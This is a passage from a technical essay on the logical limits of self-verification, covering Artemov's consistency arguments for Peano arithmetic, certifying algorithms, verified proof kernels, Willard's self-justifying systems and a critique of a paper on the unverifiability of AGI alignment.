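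Artemov (2025), in *Representing and proving the consistency of PA in PA*, answers that PA can prove consistency equivalent to the list. But he also says that the property he means, which covers only ordinary numbers, is not a sentence of PA. PA cannot prove an equivalence it cannot state, so the equivalence must rest on an informal argument that uses only PA's methods. A reader who thinks the usual sentence already expresses consistency has no reason to accept the equivalence.

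The list is also less useful than the usual consistency sentence. As we saw with Goldbach's conjecture, PA can show that if PA is consistent and proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. A contributor to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list points out that this reasoning requires the usual sentence and does not work with Artemov's statements. If some number were an exception to the conjecture, PA could construct a proof of a contradiction from it. But PA cannot rule out that the exception is one of the extra elements, in which case the "proof" would be one too, and the list covers only ordinary texts. This limitation matters because Hilbert wanted consistency proofs partly in order to trust results of this kind.

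### The two-case argument

The main difficulty is that PA can prove, without using anything about truth, that every statement on the list is provable. The two-case argument from the discussion of uniform reflection is enough, and it gives a selector. If x is *not* a proof of 0 = 1, the selector writes out the calculation that confirms this. If x *is* a proof of 0 = 1, the selector copies x and adds a few lines that derive "x is not a proof of 0 = 1" from the contradiction. PA can verify that the result is a correct proof in both cases, so this selector meets the definition.

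The argument does not require PA to be consistent. Suppose we add 0 = 1 to PA as an axiom. The same selector works for the new system, and for every text that proves a contradiction, it returns a proof that the text does not prove one. So the fact that the selector works for a system is not evidence that the system is consistent.

Heck (2019) made this objection on the mailing list in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, with technical help from the logician Albert Visser. Heck compared Artemov's notion with one based on J. B. Rosser's device, in which a text counts as a proof of a sentence only if no earlier text proves the opposite. Even a very weak system can prove that no text proves 0 = 1 in Rosser's sense, and it can prove the same about many inconsistent systems, whenever a proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before any proof of 0 = 1.

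*Properties of Selector Proofs* shows that we learn little from the existence of a selector. If a computer can check each case of a claim "for every n, F(n)", then PA proves that all the cases are provable if and only if it proves "if PA is consistent, then F(n) holds for every n". When F(n) is "n is not a proof of 0 = 1", that implication becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which is true of any system.

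The result is nontrivial for other systems. PA has no selector for the consistency of PA₁. If it had one, PA would prove "if PA is consistent, then PA₁ is consistent". PA₁ would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed this limit in 2019. So selectors are a good way to show that one system is consistent if another is, but they don't help a system certify itself.

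### Artemov's answer

Artemov (2019) replied on the mailing list that Heck had misunderstood him and had criticised a notion that Artemov himself had rejected in favour of another. Heck answered that Artemov's replacement proof, once formalised, established the same weak statement.

In later papers, Artemov agrees that the two-case selector proves every statement on the list, but denies that it proves consistency, because it offers a "fake proof" whenever x is a proof of a contradiction. He requires the selector to come from a *contentual* proof, an ordinary mathematical argument that explains why a given derivation cannot end in 0 = 1. Of the two arguments, only the truth argument does this. He replies to the complaint that this requirement brings in an informal judgment by saying that logicians already make such judgments. For example, they reject Rosser's version of consistency, which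 PA can prove, because they judge that it does not express what they mean by consistency.

This reply partly succeeds. No formal test can determine whether a formula means what we want it to mean, and we have to make that judgment before we can apply Gödel's theorem to consistency. But once we have chosen the usual consistency sentence, whether PA proves it is a purely formal question. Artemov's requirement also applies to the proof itself, so two people who agree on every formal fact could still disagree about whether PA has proved its consistency.

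In Grobner's precise version of the requirement, the better selector must collect the axioms that a derivation uses, prove that this finite set is consistent, and conclude that the derivation is not a proof of 0 = 1. He shows that every system that extends PA in the language of arithmetic has such a selector, provided a computer can recognise its axioms. He does not assume that the system is consistent, so the result also covers inconsistent systems.

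We can therefore take PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1 again. Let d be the derivation whose only line is that axiom. The system proves every line of d, so it proves that every line of d is true. It also proves that 0 = 1 is not true, so it proves that 0 = 1 is not a line of d, although 0 = 1 is the only line of d. The truth selector has certified a contradiction, as the two-case selector did.

A human reader would object at the start, because 0 = 1 is plainly false, but most inconsistencies are less obvious. A reader who had accepted a subtly inconsistent set of axioms would also accept each of the selector's arguments. Artemov grants that the value of such a proof depends on how much we already trust the system. He has shown that someone who accepts PA can take any given derivation and argue, without assuming anything beyond PA, that it contains no contradiction. Popular accounts of Gödel's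 theorem tend to leave this out. Another message on the list, *Forward*, describes the general position as tenable but not new.

### What this means for theorem provers and AI

Artemov says his result removes a supposed logical barrier to theorem provers and AI systems that verify themselves. He says safe and reliable AI faces no metaphysical limit and is now a matter of engineering, alignment and formal verification. He also thinks the result undercuts the argument of Lucas and Penrose, because a machine can certify the consistency of its actual derivations.

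Artemov also gives the example of engineers who prove in PA that a program never divides by zero, whatever its input. Strictly speaking, to conclude that the program is safe on each input, they must also assume that PA is consistent. Artemov argues that they can drop this assumption, because PA now proves its own consistency.

Selectors don't remove the general need to assume that what Peano arithmetic (PA) proves is true. If they did, PA could prove "if PA proves that this program never divides by zero, then it never does" even for programs it can't otherwise prove safe. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only when it can already prove that the program never divides by zero. When engineers have an actual proof, PA can confirm its conclusion, but this doesn't require selectors.

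Artemov's practical advice is still sound, because a system can provide a proof for each of its outputs whether or not PA can prove its own consistency.

### Algorithms that return evidence

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and colleagues, 2011) surveys programs that attach a certificate to every answer. A standard example tests whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

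Suppose a teacher wants to divide a class into a red team and a blue team, keeping children who have quarrelled with each other on different teams. Ann has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cal, Cal with Dee, Dee with Eve, and Eve with Ann. A program puts Ann on the red team. Ben and Eve have quarrelled with Ann, so they go on the blue team. Cal has quarrelled with Ben, and Dee with Eve, so Cal and Dee both go on the red team, but they have quarrelled with each other.

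A certifying program does more than report that no division exists. It traces the two assignments back to the child where they meet, from Cal through Ben to Ann and from Dee through Eve to Ann. Both routes have the same length, so together with the quarrel between Cal and Dee they form a loop with an odd number of children, here five. Colours have to alternate around a loop, which is impossible when the number is odd, so the loop proves that the teacher cannot divide the class.

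If the program finds no conflict, it returns the two teams, and the checker confirms that each quarrel is between children on different teams. If it returns a loop, the checker confirms that each child in it has quarrelled with the next and that the number of children is odd. Both checks are much simpler than the search. A faulty program may fail to produce a valid certificate, leaving the teacher without an answer, but it cannot make a correct checker accept a wrong answer.

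Mehlhorn and Näher had learned the value of this from LEDA, their library of algorithms. It included a test of whether one can draw a network without lines crossing. A user sent them a network that the test had wrongly rejected, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They later added certificates for both answers.

A yes-or-no question can have a short certificate for one answer but not for the other. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, asked whether one can colour the whole numbers with two colours so that no three numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, and a list of 7,824 colours proves it. It is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825, and their proof of that took up about 200 terabytes.

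Some questions have no complete system of certificates. If a program stops on input 0, a record of its run proves that it does. But no checker that always finishes can accept a certificate for every program that runs forever on input 0 and for no others. If one existed, a computer could decide whether any given program stops on input 0 by running it while searching through all possible certificates, and Turing's theorem rules that out.

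### Checking a program with its own answers

In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1989) developed a way to check programs that return only an answer. Their checker runs the program on further inputs and looks for inconsistent answers. It must approve a correct program's answer and catch a wrong answer, each with probability as close to 1 as the user likes.

One of their examples is a program P that decides whether two networks, A and B, are the same apart from the names of their points. If P outputs "the same", the checker runs P on more inputs to find which point of A matches which point of B, then tests the matching directly.

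How to check the answer "different" is less obvious. The checker secretly tosses a coin, copies A if it lands heads or B if it lands tails, and shuffles the names of the copy's points. It then asks P whether the shuffled network is the same as A. A correct program answers "the same" after heads and "different" after tails. But if P was wrong and A and B are really the same, a shuffled copy of A looks just like a shuffled copy of B, so P's answer cannot depend on the coin toss and is the expected one only half the time. The chance that P then passes 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

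P provides all the evidence about itself, but the result is trustworthy because P has no access to the result of the coin flip. This does not conflict with Rice's theorem, because the checker approves only P's answer about one pair of networks. A program that answers correctly for A and B and incorrectly for every other pair might pass. Blum and Kannan also require the checker to be faster than any program that solves the problem, so that the checker can't just be a second program with the same mistakes.

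### AI systems and proof kernels

The same division of labour is now common in AI systems that do mathematics. For example, a language model proposes a proof in Lean, and Lean's *kernel*, a comparatively small program, checks it. Nobody needs to know how the model works or how often it makes mistakes. If the kernel and the axioms are sound, a system that shows only the proofs the kernel accepts is a sound certifier. It abstains whenever it finds no proof.

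*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that also uses Lean during training. AlphaProof attempts millions of formal problems and learns from the attempts that Lean accepts. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean by hand.

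At the 2025 Olympiad, systems from several companies solved five of the six problems. Those from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their solutions in ordinary English, and experienced mathematicians had to read and grade them. Harmonic's system, described in *Aristotle* (Achim, Best and colleagues, 2025), produced proofs in Lean. Lean checks the proofs, so a reader only has to confirm that the Lean statements match the problems.

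In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to solve a problem of Paul Erdős about when one product of factorials divides another. The final result was a proof in Lean, and the kernel established that the theorem followed from Lean's axioms. It is hard to learn from a Lean proof why a theorem is true, so Sothanaphan (2026) translated the proof into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*.

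### Who checks the checker?

A kernel is still a program and can contain mistakes. Since kernels are short, several researchers have tried to prove that particular ones are correct. To do this they need a proof checker, either a different one or the one they are verifying.

In *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison used the theorem prover HOL Light to study its own kernel of about 400 lines. By Gödel's theorem, if HOL Light's logic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so Harrison proved two related results. In HOL Light's ordinary logic, he proved that the logic without its axiom of infinity is consistent. After adding an axiom that provides a much larger infinite set, he proved that the ordinary logic is consistent. His model of the kernel was detailed but not exact, and it left out the rules for introducing new definitions.

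Jared Davis's prover Milawa can replace its own proof checker. It starts with a simple checker that accepts only long, explicit proofs. A user can install a faster one after proving, with the current checker, that whatever the new one accepts has a proof of the original kind. This resembles the successor problem, but it requires proving only that acceptance by the new checker implies provability by the old rules, not that "if P is provable, then P is true". The program treats provable sentences as theorems because Davis wrote it to do so, much as Weaver's agents act on "A is assertible" because of their rule for acting.

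That rule is safe only if Milawa's logic is sound. *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover is Sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) proves that it is, using another prover, HOL4. The paper also proves that Milawa's 2,000-line kernel follows the logic, and that it prints only true statements when it runs on a verified version of Lisp. This theorem extends down to the machine code, but it assumes that the paper's description of the processor is accurate, and anyone who relies on the theorem must also trust HOL4.

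Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proved a similar theorem about Candle, a version of HOL Light. Every theorem that Candle's machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic that HOL Light uses. They also worked in HOL4, which has essentially the same logic as Candle and so cannot prove outright that this logic is sound. Their result therefore assumes that a suitable universe of sets exists.

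*Lean4Lean* (Mario Carneiro, 2024) describes a checker for Lean written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Carneiro aims to prove in Lean that this checker follows Lean's rules correctly, but had completed only the first steps when he published the paper. Even a finished proof would not show that the rules themselves are consistent. In his 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, Carneiro proved that they are, but only by assuming that certain very large infinite sets exist. The usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that these sets exist.

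These projects reduce what a user has to trust without eliminating it. Instead of thousands of lines of code, the user must trust a statement of the logic's rules, a description of a processor, an assumption about sets, and whichever prover checked the argument. This is usually a good exchange, because logicians have studied such assumptions for decades and a mistake in a kernel is much more likely than a contradiction in set theory.

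### Does the formal statement say what was wanted?

Even a perfect checker establishes only the statement it is given. Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of names and asks for a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input.

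Mistakes of this kind are easy to make in Lean. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0. These conventions are convenient and consistent, but they can make a statement that looks like a familiar theorem true or false for the wrong reason.

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle a formal version of another Erdős problem, number 124 on Thomas Bloom's website. The problem concerns which numbers are sums of distinct powers of certain bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. Aristotle found a proof and Lean accepted it. But Erdős and his colleagues had posed the problem in more than one form, and Aristotle had solved a much easier version, in which the sums may include 1 as the zeroth power of each base. The harder version, from a 1996 paper, remained open. Lean had checked the proof correctly, and people discovered the difference by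 comparing the formal statement with the old papers.

The problem Barreto solved had a similar defect. Erdős's original wording allowed trivial answers, so mathematicians first had to decide which version he had probably meant.

No certificate can close this gap completely. To prove that a formal statement matches somebody's intention, we would need a formal description of the intention, which could also be wrong. People can still reduce the risk by reading the statement carefully, since it is usually far shorter than its proof. They can also test it on cases where they know the answer, as the programmer could have done by sorting three names.

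Certifying outputs one at a time works well in mathematics, where people mostly agree on what the words mean. It is harder when the requirement is that a machine be safe. A computer can easily check that a car's chosen speed is never above 30 km/h, but that does not show that 30 km/h is safe on an icy road.

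## Which assumptions the limits need in logic and computing

The limits assume that one guarantee has to cover everything, and certifying outputs one at a time works because it drops that assumption. Abstaining, judging a single program, and accepting high probability instead of certainty each drop another. The theorems also rest on technical assumptions about arithmetic, proofs, axioms and memory. Logicians have found ways to avoid these too, though the resulting guarantee is often weaker than it sounds.

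### Enough arithmetic

Willard studied how weak a system must be to escape Gödel's second theorem. He calls a system self-justifying if it is consistent and one of its own theorems or axioms states that it is. To build one, he adds the axiom "this system, with this axiom included, is consistent". Adding this axiom to PA produces a contradiction, but *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (Willard, 2018) describes weaker systems in which it does not.

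These systems treat addition and multiplication as relations between three numbers. They can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 and prove that if x × y = z, then y × x = z. But they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product, which PA can prove.

How much else a system must give up depends on its rules of proof. Some of Willard's systems keep the ordinary rules but cannot prove that every number has a next number. Others can prove that next numbers and sums always exist, but they use a more restricted proof method called semantic tableaux, which lacks modus ponens, the rule that derives Q from P and "if P, then Q".

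In 1994, Robert Solovay, building on work by Pavel Pudlák and others, told Willard of a proof that no natural system with modus ponens can prove both that every number has a next one and that the system itself is consistent. Willard showed that natural systems that also prove that any two numbers have a sum and a product cannot prove their own consistency even without modus ponens.

Multiplication matters because it makes numbers grow fast. Doubling 2 a hundred times gives a number with 102 binary digits, while squaring it a hundred times gives one with about 10³⁰ binary digits. Gödel's argument needs very large numbers to encode proofs about other proofs. Roughly, a system that cannot prove that such numbers exist cannot complete the argument.

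Willard's systems can still prove a version of every theorem of PA that has the form "for every number, …". If PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, for example, so do they. But they do without modus ponens, which mathematicians use whenever they prove a lemma and then rely on it. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, notes that removing such steps can lengthen a proof by more than any fixed tower of exponentials.

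The system takes its consistency statement as an axiom instead of deriving it from anything more evident, so Willard has to show from outside the system that adding it is safe. He compares the axiom to an instinctive faith and accepts that this is less than a full proof. He also argues that engineers working on problems such as global warming can manage without short proofs that gigantic numbers exist. That is probably true, but it is hard to see how the consistency axiom would improve their calculations.

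### The meaning of "provable"

Gödel's second theorem also depends on how a system expresses provability. Logicians call a provability predicate standard if it satisfies the derivability conditions D1, D2 and D3, as *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) explains. If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, some non-standard predicates apply to exactly the same sentences as the standard one, but PA proves that they do not apply to 0 = 1.

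Solomon Feferman found an example that uses a cautious description of PA's axioms. The description takes the axioms in order and admits each one only if no contradiction follows from the axioms up to and including it. If PA is consistent, every axiom passes, so the description is correct. PA can also prove that the admitted axioms are consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and the last of these in the order would have failed the test.

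*Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) uses the example to argue for stating the second theorem more carefully. D1 still holds for Feferman's predicate because PA can prove that any particular finite set of its axioms is consistent, and D2 holds because we can still join two proofs. D3 fails because, to confirm that a text is a proof in Feferman's sense, we must know that its axioms never lead to a contradiction, and no simple calculation on the text establishes that.

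Rosser's device, which ignores a proof if an earlier text proves the opposite, gives another example. PA has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, say text number k, so only a text before k could count as a Rosser proof of 0 = 1. PA can check each of those texts and so prove that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) reports that this holds for every Rosser predicate, and that some of these predicates satisfy D2 while others satisfy D3. None can satisfy both, because they all satisfy D1 and Löb's theorem would then apply.

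Neither predicate should reassure us that a system is consistent. If we add 0 = 1 to PA as an axiom, Feferman's description stops just before the contradiction appears, so it describes a smaller system than the one we are using. Rosser's device can also make an inconsistent system appear consistent, as Heck pointed out against Artemov, because it ignores a proof of any sentence whose negation has an earlier proof. To know that either predicate matches what the system proves, we must already know that the system is consistent.

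*What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) describes D1, D2 and D3 as ruling out Rosser's predicate. These conditions reflect what people do with proofs, so they are more than a convenient definition that saves the theorem. For example, anyone who has a proof of P and a proof of "if P, then Q" will combine them to prove Q, and a predicate that fails D2 does not allow for that.

### Axioms that no computer can recognise

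If we take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, we cannot express the resulting theory's consistency in the language of arithmetic in the usual way, because by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic defines the set of axioms. *A classification of incompleteness statements* (Towsner and Walsh, 2025) therefore studies theories in a language that can describe sets of numbers as well as numbers.

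They consider two kinds of claim. "Some-set" claims begin "there is a set of numbers such that", and "every-set" claims begin "for every set of numbers". Towsner and Walsh then ask three questions about a theory:

- On which kind of claim is the theory never wrong?
- Which kind of claim defines its axioms?
- For which kind does the theory prove that it is never wrong?

A limit like Gödel's holds in only two of the eight combinations of answers. In those two, a theory that is sound for one kind of claim, and whose axioms are defined by the other kind, cannot prove its own soundness for the first kind. In the other six, some sound or partly sound theories do prove their own soundness for the kind of claim in question.

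The simplest construction starts with a strong, sound theory U. Let T have all the axioms of U if U never proves a false some-set claim, and no axioms otherwise. Then T never proves a false some-set claim, by an argument with two cases. If U never proves one, neither does T, because the two theories have the same axioms. If U does prove one, T has no axioms and proves only truths of logic. Since U is in fact sound, T has exactly the axioms of U, and this argument is a proof in T.

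As in Turing's trick with the tower of theories, the result depends entirely on how the theory is described. To find out whether a sentence is an axiom of T, we must first know whether U makes mistakes, so a computer cannot check proofs in T from its definition. Towsner and Walsh show that in two of the six cases, a sufficiently strong theory also proves that its definition leaves out something it in fact proves. Under another correct definition of its axioms, the same theory proves that it is not reliable.

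Walsh had earlier proved one of the two surviving limits without self-reference, and the joint paper does the same for the other. This suggests that sentences such as Löb's L are a convenient way to prove such limits rather than their cause.

### Existential and universal claims

A system might aim to recognise all the truths of one particular kind. Cantone, Omodeo and Savino, in *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary*, a paper for an Italian logic conference in June 2026, ask when this is possible. They require three things of a system K:

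1. A computer can list the sentences that K accepts.
2. Every sentence that K accepts is true.
3. K accepts every true sentence of the chosen kind.

They call this combination recursive self-identification, although the sentences need not be about K at all.

The combination is possible for simple existential claims, which are claims that some number has a property a computer can check. An example is "Some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes." K can try every number for every such claim, and accept a claim when it finds a number that works. PA also achieves the combination if it is sound.

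For universal claims, such as Goldbach's conjecture, K cannot accept every true one without also accepting a false one. The diagonal lemma gives a universal sentence G that is true exactly when K does not accept G. If K accepted G, then G would be false, which the second requirement rules out. So K does not accept G, which makes G a true universal sentence that K has missed. Cantone and colleagues show that this result is equivalent to a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that every sound formal system with some arithmetic leaves a true universal sentence unproved. This theorem applies to Willard's systems if they are sound, even though the second incompleteness theorem does not.

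The difference matters for safety. "This program will at some point delete a file it should have kept" is an existential claim, which a record of the deletion would prove. "This program will never do so" is a universal claim. A computer can therefore list all the faulty programs, but no computer can list exactly the faultless ones. If a program is not on the list of faulty ones after a year, that is very weak evidence that it is faultless, because its fault may take longer to find.

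Cantone and colleagues also give a general test for any kind of sentence that a computer can recognise. Recursive self-identification is possible for that kind exactly when a computer can list the true sentences of that kind. They say that this is easy to prove and does not strengthen the classical results.

One of their distinctions is less sharp than they suggest. K also fails on more complex existential claims, such as "there is a number beyond which the program never fails". They prove this by a separate argument because the usual sentence G does not have the right form, but a small change fixes that. Let G be equivalent to "K does not accept the sentence 'there is a z such that G'", where z does not appear in G. The extra phrase changes the form of G but not its meaning. If K accepted the longer sentence, that sentence would be true, so G would be true and K would not accept it. This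 is a contradiction, so K does not accept the longer sentence. That makes G true, and the longer sentence with it, so K misses a true sentence for much the same reason as before.

### Machines with limited memory

Turing's and Rice's theorems concern programs with no limit on their memory. Real machines have one, and this makes a large difference in principle.

Suppose a lift's controller has 20 bits of memory, and we want to know whether the lift can ever move with its doors open. The controller has 2²⁰ states, or about a million. A checker can begin with the starting state, work out where each possible button press leads, and mark every state it reaches. When it finds no new states, it checks whether the lift moves with its doors open in any marked state. This checker always finishes and gives the right answer for every controller of that size.

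Checking every state of a finite machine can take impractically long. A machine with 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of states is about 40 billion digits long.

A machine also cannot use this method on itself, since marking the states of a 20-bit controller takes about a million bits. Other methods need less memory, but none can give a correct answer for every machine of a given size and also fit inside one of those machines with memory to spare. Otherwise, that machine could run the checker on itself and do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

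Engineers often avoid the search. If a car's program ends by capping its speed at 30 km/h, and nothing can alter or bypass that step, a proof of a few lines shows that the cap holds for every state of the program's memory.

### Every finite size at once

Undecidability comes back if one procedure has to settle claims about finite systems of every size. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no computer can list exactly the sentences that are true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a group of people and the relation "is taller than". Some sentences are true in all finite structures but not in all infinite ones. For example, if no two people are the same height, any finite group has a tallest member, but an infinite group may not.

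The proof represents a program's run as a structure. Given a program p, we write a sentence stating that p begins in its starting state, that each moment follows from the one before by p's rules, and that p eventually stops. If p stops, its run is a finite structure in which this sentence is true; otherwise, no such structure exists. So the sentence's negation is true in all finite structures exactly when p runs forever. Anyone with Trakhtenbrot's list could then decide whether p stops by running p while checking the list for the negation.

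Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies this to AI. The static half of the paper covers systems that do not change during the check. He argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly capable system "infallibly, completely, and tractably", meaning always correctly, without missing any safe system, and in reasonable time. If the possible inputs are unlimited, Rice's and Gödel's theorems apply. One objection is that real hardware is finite. Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can settle any one finite structure, but he argues that a useful certificate would have to cover all possible finite hardware, since the system might modify itself, and that Trakhtenbrot's theorem then applies.

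The guarantee in this last step is stronger than safety requires. A program that rewrites itself on a particular computer stores the new version in memory, so every version it could produce is already among that computer's finitely many states. If it could take over other computers, the certificate would need a larger but still finite limit. Trakhtenbrot's theorem matters only if the guarantee has to hold for machines of *every* size.

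Even then, the theorem concerns a procedure that must handle every possible specification. A particular specification may hold at all sizes for a simple reason, as the speed limit does. Similarly, Rice's theorem does not prevent us from certifying a particular program for all of its infinitely many inputs, though Gumbau Mezquita concludes that it does. For example, a program that ignores its input and always prints 0 is easy to certify.

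His argument about computational difficulty is stronger. He argues that checking even one finite structure can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory growing no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. He acknowledges that this is true only of the worst specifications. He also claims that, if P ≠ PSPACE, some of them allow no procedure faster than exponential time. This doesn't follow, because P ≠ PSPACE rules out only polynomial time, and some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential.

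His example is chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions, far too many to search. But exhaustive checking is often unnecessary. For instance, anyone who knows the rules can prove, without searching any positions, that a player with only a king left will never give checkmate.

The static half therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that if P ≠ PSPACE, no single procedure can quickly give the right answer for every specification, even on finite machines. This leaves open whether somebody can prove a particular safety property of a particular AI system.

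### Contradictions up to a given length

A limit on size also helps in logic. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no text of at most n symbols is a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". If PA is consistent, it proves Con(n) for each n, but it cannot prove that Con(n) holds for every n.

A PA proof that checks every text grows exponentially with n. Pudlák showed that truth formulas, which Artemov's selector also uses, give proofs whose length is bounded by a polynomial in n. Multiplying n by ten multiplies this bound by a roughly fixed factor.

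Harvey Friedman had already shown in 1979 that the proofs cannot be *very* short. For some ε > 0, every proof of Con(n) in PA has at least n^ε symbols. The argument is a finite version of Gödel's. Let D(n) be a sentence stating that D(n) itself has no proof in PA of at most n symbols. If it had such a proof, it would be false, and PA could confirm this and reach a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, D(n) is true. PA can prove D(n) by checking every text of at most n symbols, but the proof must be longer than n symbols. A short argument derives D from Con, so Con cannot have a very short proof either.

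Pudlák points out that Friedman's result implies Gödel's second theorem. If PA could prove the general statement of consistency, it could prove any Con(n) by substituting n into it. Writing n takes only about as many symbols as n has digits, so the extra length would grow with the logarithm of n. For large enough n, the proof would therefore be shorter than the n^ε symbols that Friedman's result requires. If ε were one half, for example, ruling out contradictions of up to a trillion symbols would take at least a million symbols, whereas writing a trillion in binary takes 40 digits.

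A proof of Con(n) in PA won't help somebody who doubts PA. Pudlák is more interested in whether a weak theory can give short proofs of Con(n) for a much stronger one. He conjectures that for every theory there is a stronger one whose Con(n) it can prove only with proofs that grow faster than any polynomial in n. Nobody has proved this conjecture, and doing so must be very hard, because it would imply that P ≠ NP.

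*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains what such a result would mean for a sceptic named Ulphia, who understands claims about proofs of limited length but not claims about all proofs. If she trusted only a weak theory, any proof she accepted would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so she would have little reason to stop looking for longer contradictions.

*Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) adds to PA a "slow" consistency statement, which covers the induction axioms in stages that arrive extremely late. PA does not prove this statement, so the new system is slightly stronger. Yet PA can prove that the new system has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols, and the length of PA's proofs of this grows only polynomially in n. So an agent like M₁, which reasons in PA, could give limited approval to a successor that proves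 slightly more than it does. It is still unknown whether PA has similarly short proofs for PA₁, which adds the ordinary consistency statement.

### What each escape costs

| Assumption dropped | Result lost | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Enough arithmetic | Gödel's second theorem | The system cannot prove that products always exist, and it may have to do without modus ponens; its consistency is an axiom |
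| A standard provability predicate | Gödel's second theorem | The "consistency" proved may hold even for an inconsistent system |
| Axioms that a computer can recognise | The limit on self-trust, in six of Towsner and Walsh's eight cases | A computer cannot check proofs from the theory's definition |
| Coverage of universal claims | Gödel's first theorem | A system can confirm every fault, but not every absence of faults |
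| Unlimited memory | Turing's and Rice's theorems | An exact check exists, but it may take far too long |
| Structures of every finite size | Trakhtenbrot's theorem | The guarantee stops at a chosen size |
| Proofs of every length | Gödel's second theorem | Each limit needs its own proof, and the proofs get longer |

A deployed language model meets the computability requirement. It consists of a fixed set of numbers and a program that calculates with them, sometimes choosing the next word at random. Anyone who can use the model can therefore write a program that submits its own text to the model and does the opposite of what the model predicts. If the operator limits the length of answers, the model also always finishes. So it cannot correctly answer yes or no about every program that people might run elsewhere with unlimited memory.

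A model does not meet the conditions on consistency and provability. It can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a theorem that assumes consistency does not apply to its answers. It may also accept P and "if P, then Q" but reject Q, which violates D2. Löb's theorem therefore does not rule out a model telling its users that everything it says is true.

Whether memory is unlimited depends on what we count as the system. A model that can read at most 1,000 words or word fragments, from a vocabulary of 100,000, has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is too many to test but still finite. If the model can also save files and start programs on other computers, its behaviour depends on those files and computers too, and it may be convenient to treat their memory as unlimited. Similarly, a model that writes proofs in Lean need not be consistent, but Lean's logic includes enough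 arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply to it if that logic is consistent.

What a company can establish also depends on how many inputs and programs its claim covers. Suppose its model writes a program that sorts names only by comparing them. The company can establish that the program sorts any ten different names by testing all 3,628,800 orders. Showing that it sorts lists of any length requires a proof, which is usually easy to find for a sorting program. But Rice's theorem shows that the model cannot tell every correct sorting program from every incorrect one.

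## What an outside checker adds

If a company's model cannot tell every correct sorting program from every incorrect one, an outside checker that is also a computer program has the same limit. Asking such a checker to review the model's work therefore doesn't remove the limit, although people often take the theorems to mean that a system needs an outside judge because it cannot certify itself.

Suppose the company uses a rival's model, B, which always answers yes or no and gives the same answer to the same question. B will also be wrong about any program that submits its own text to B and does the opposite of what B predicts, regardless of who owns B.

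The company's own model, A, and another checker, B, may each be right about a program built to defeat the other. Together they still cannot settle every program, because a group of checkers with a fixed rule for combining their verdicts has the same limit as one checker. Rice's theorem is therefore a reason to try a different checker on a particular program that A cannot settle, but it gives no reason to prefer one from outside the company.

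### A tower of supervisors

One response is to add more supervisors, each checking the one below. Gumbau Mezquita argues in the second half of his paper that this never ends. He first represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns any program into its next version, and requires that programs that behave alike have next versions that behave alike. He then asks whether an algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its next version will keep its status as safe or unsafe.

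No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program keeps its safety status under Φ, provided that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe and that a program that never answers is unsafe and stays unsafe under Φ. Keeping the same status is then a nontrivial extensional property, because the silent program has it and the program that Φ makes unsafe does not, so Rice's theorem applies.

Gumbau Mezquita's own example contradicts his inference that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if we know that the present one is. In the example, "safe" means that a program answers every input, and Φ changes each program so that it answers at most input 0. No program that Φ produces is safe, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe also knows that the next one won't be. The undecidable question in the example is whether the present version is safe, which Rice's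 theorem already covers.

A system can have a lasting certificate even if its behaviour never stops changing, though he also concludes that it can't. Suppose a car learns new routes every night, but its last step always caps the speed at 30 km/h and no update can alter that step. A short proof shows that every future version keeps to the limit, however else the car's behaviour changes.

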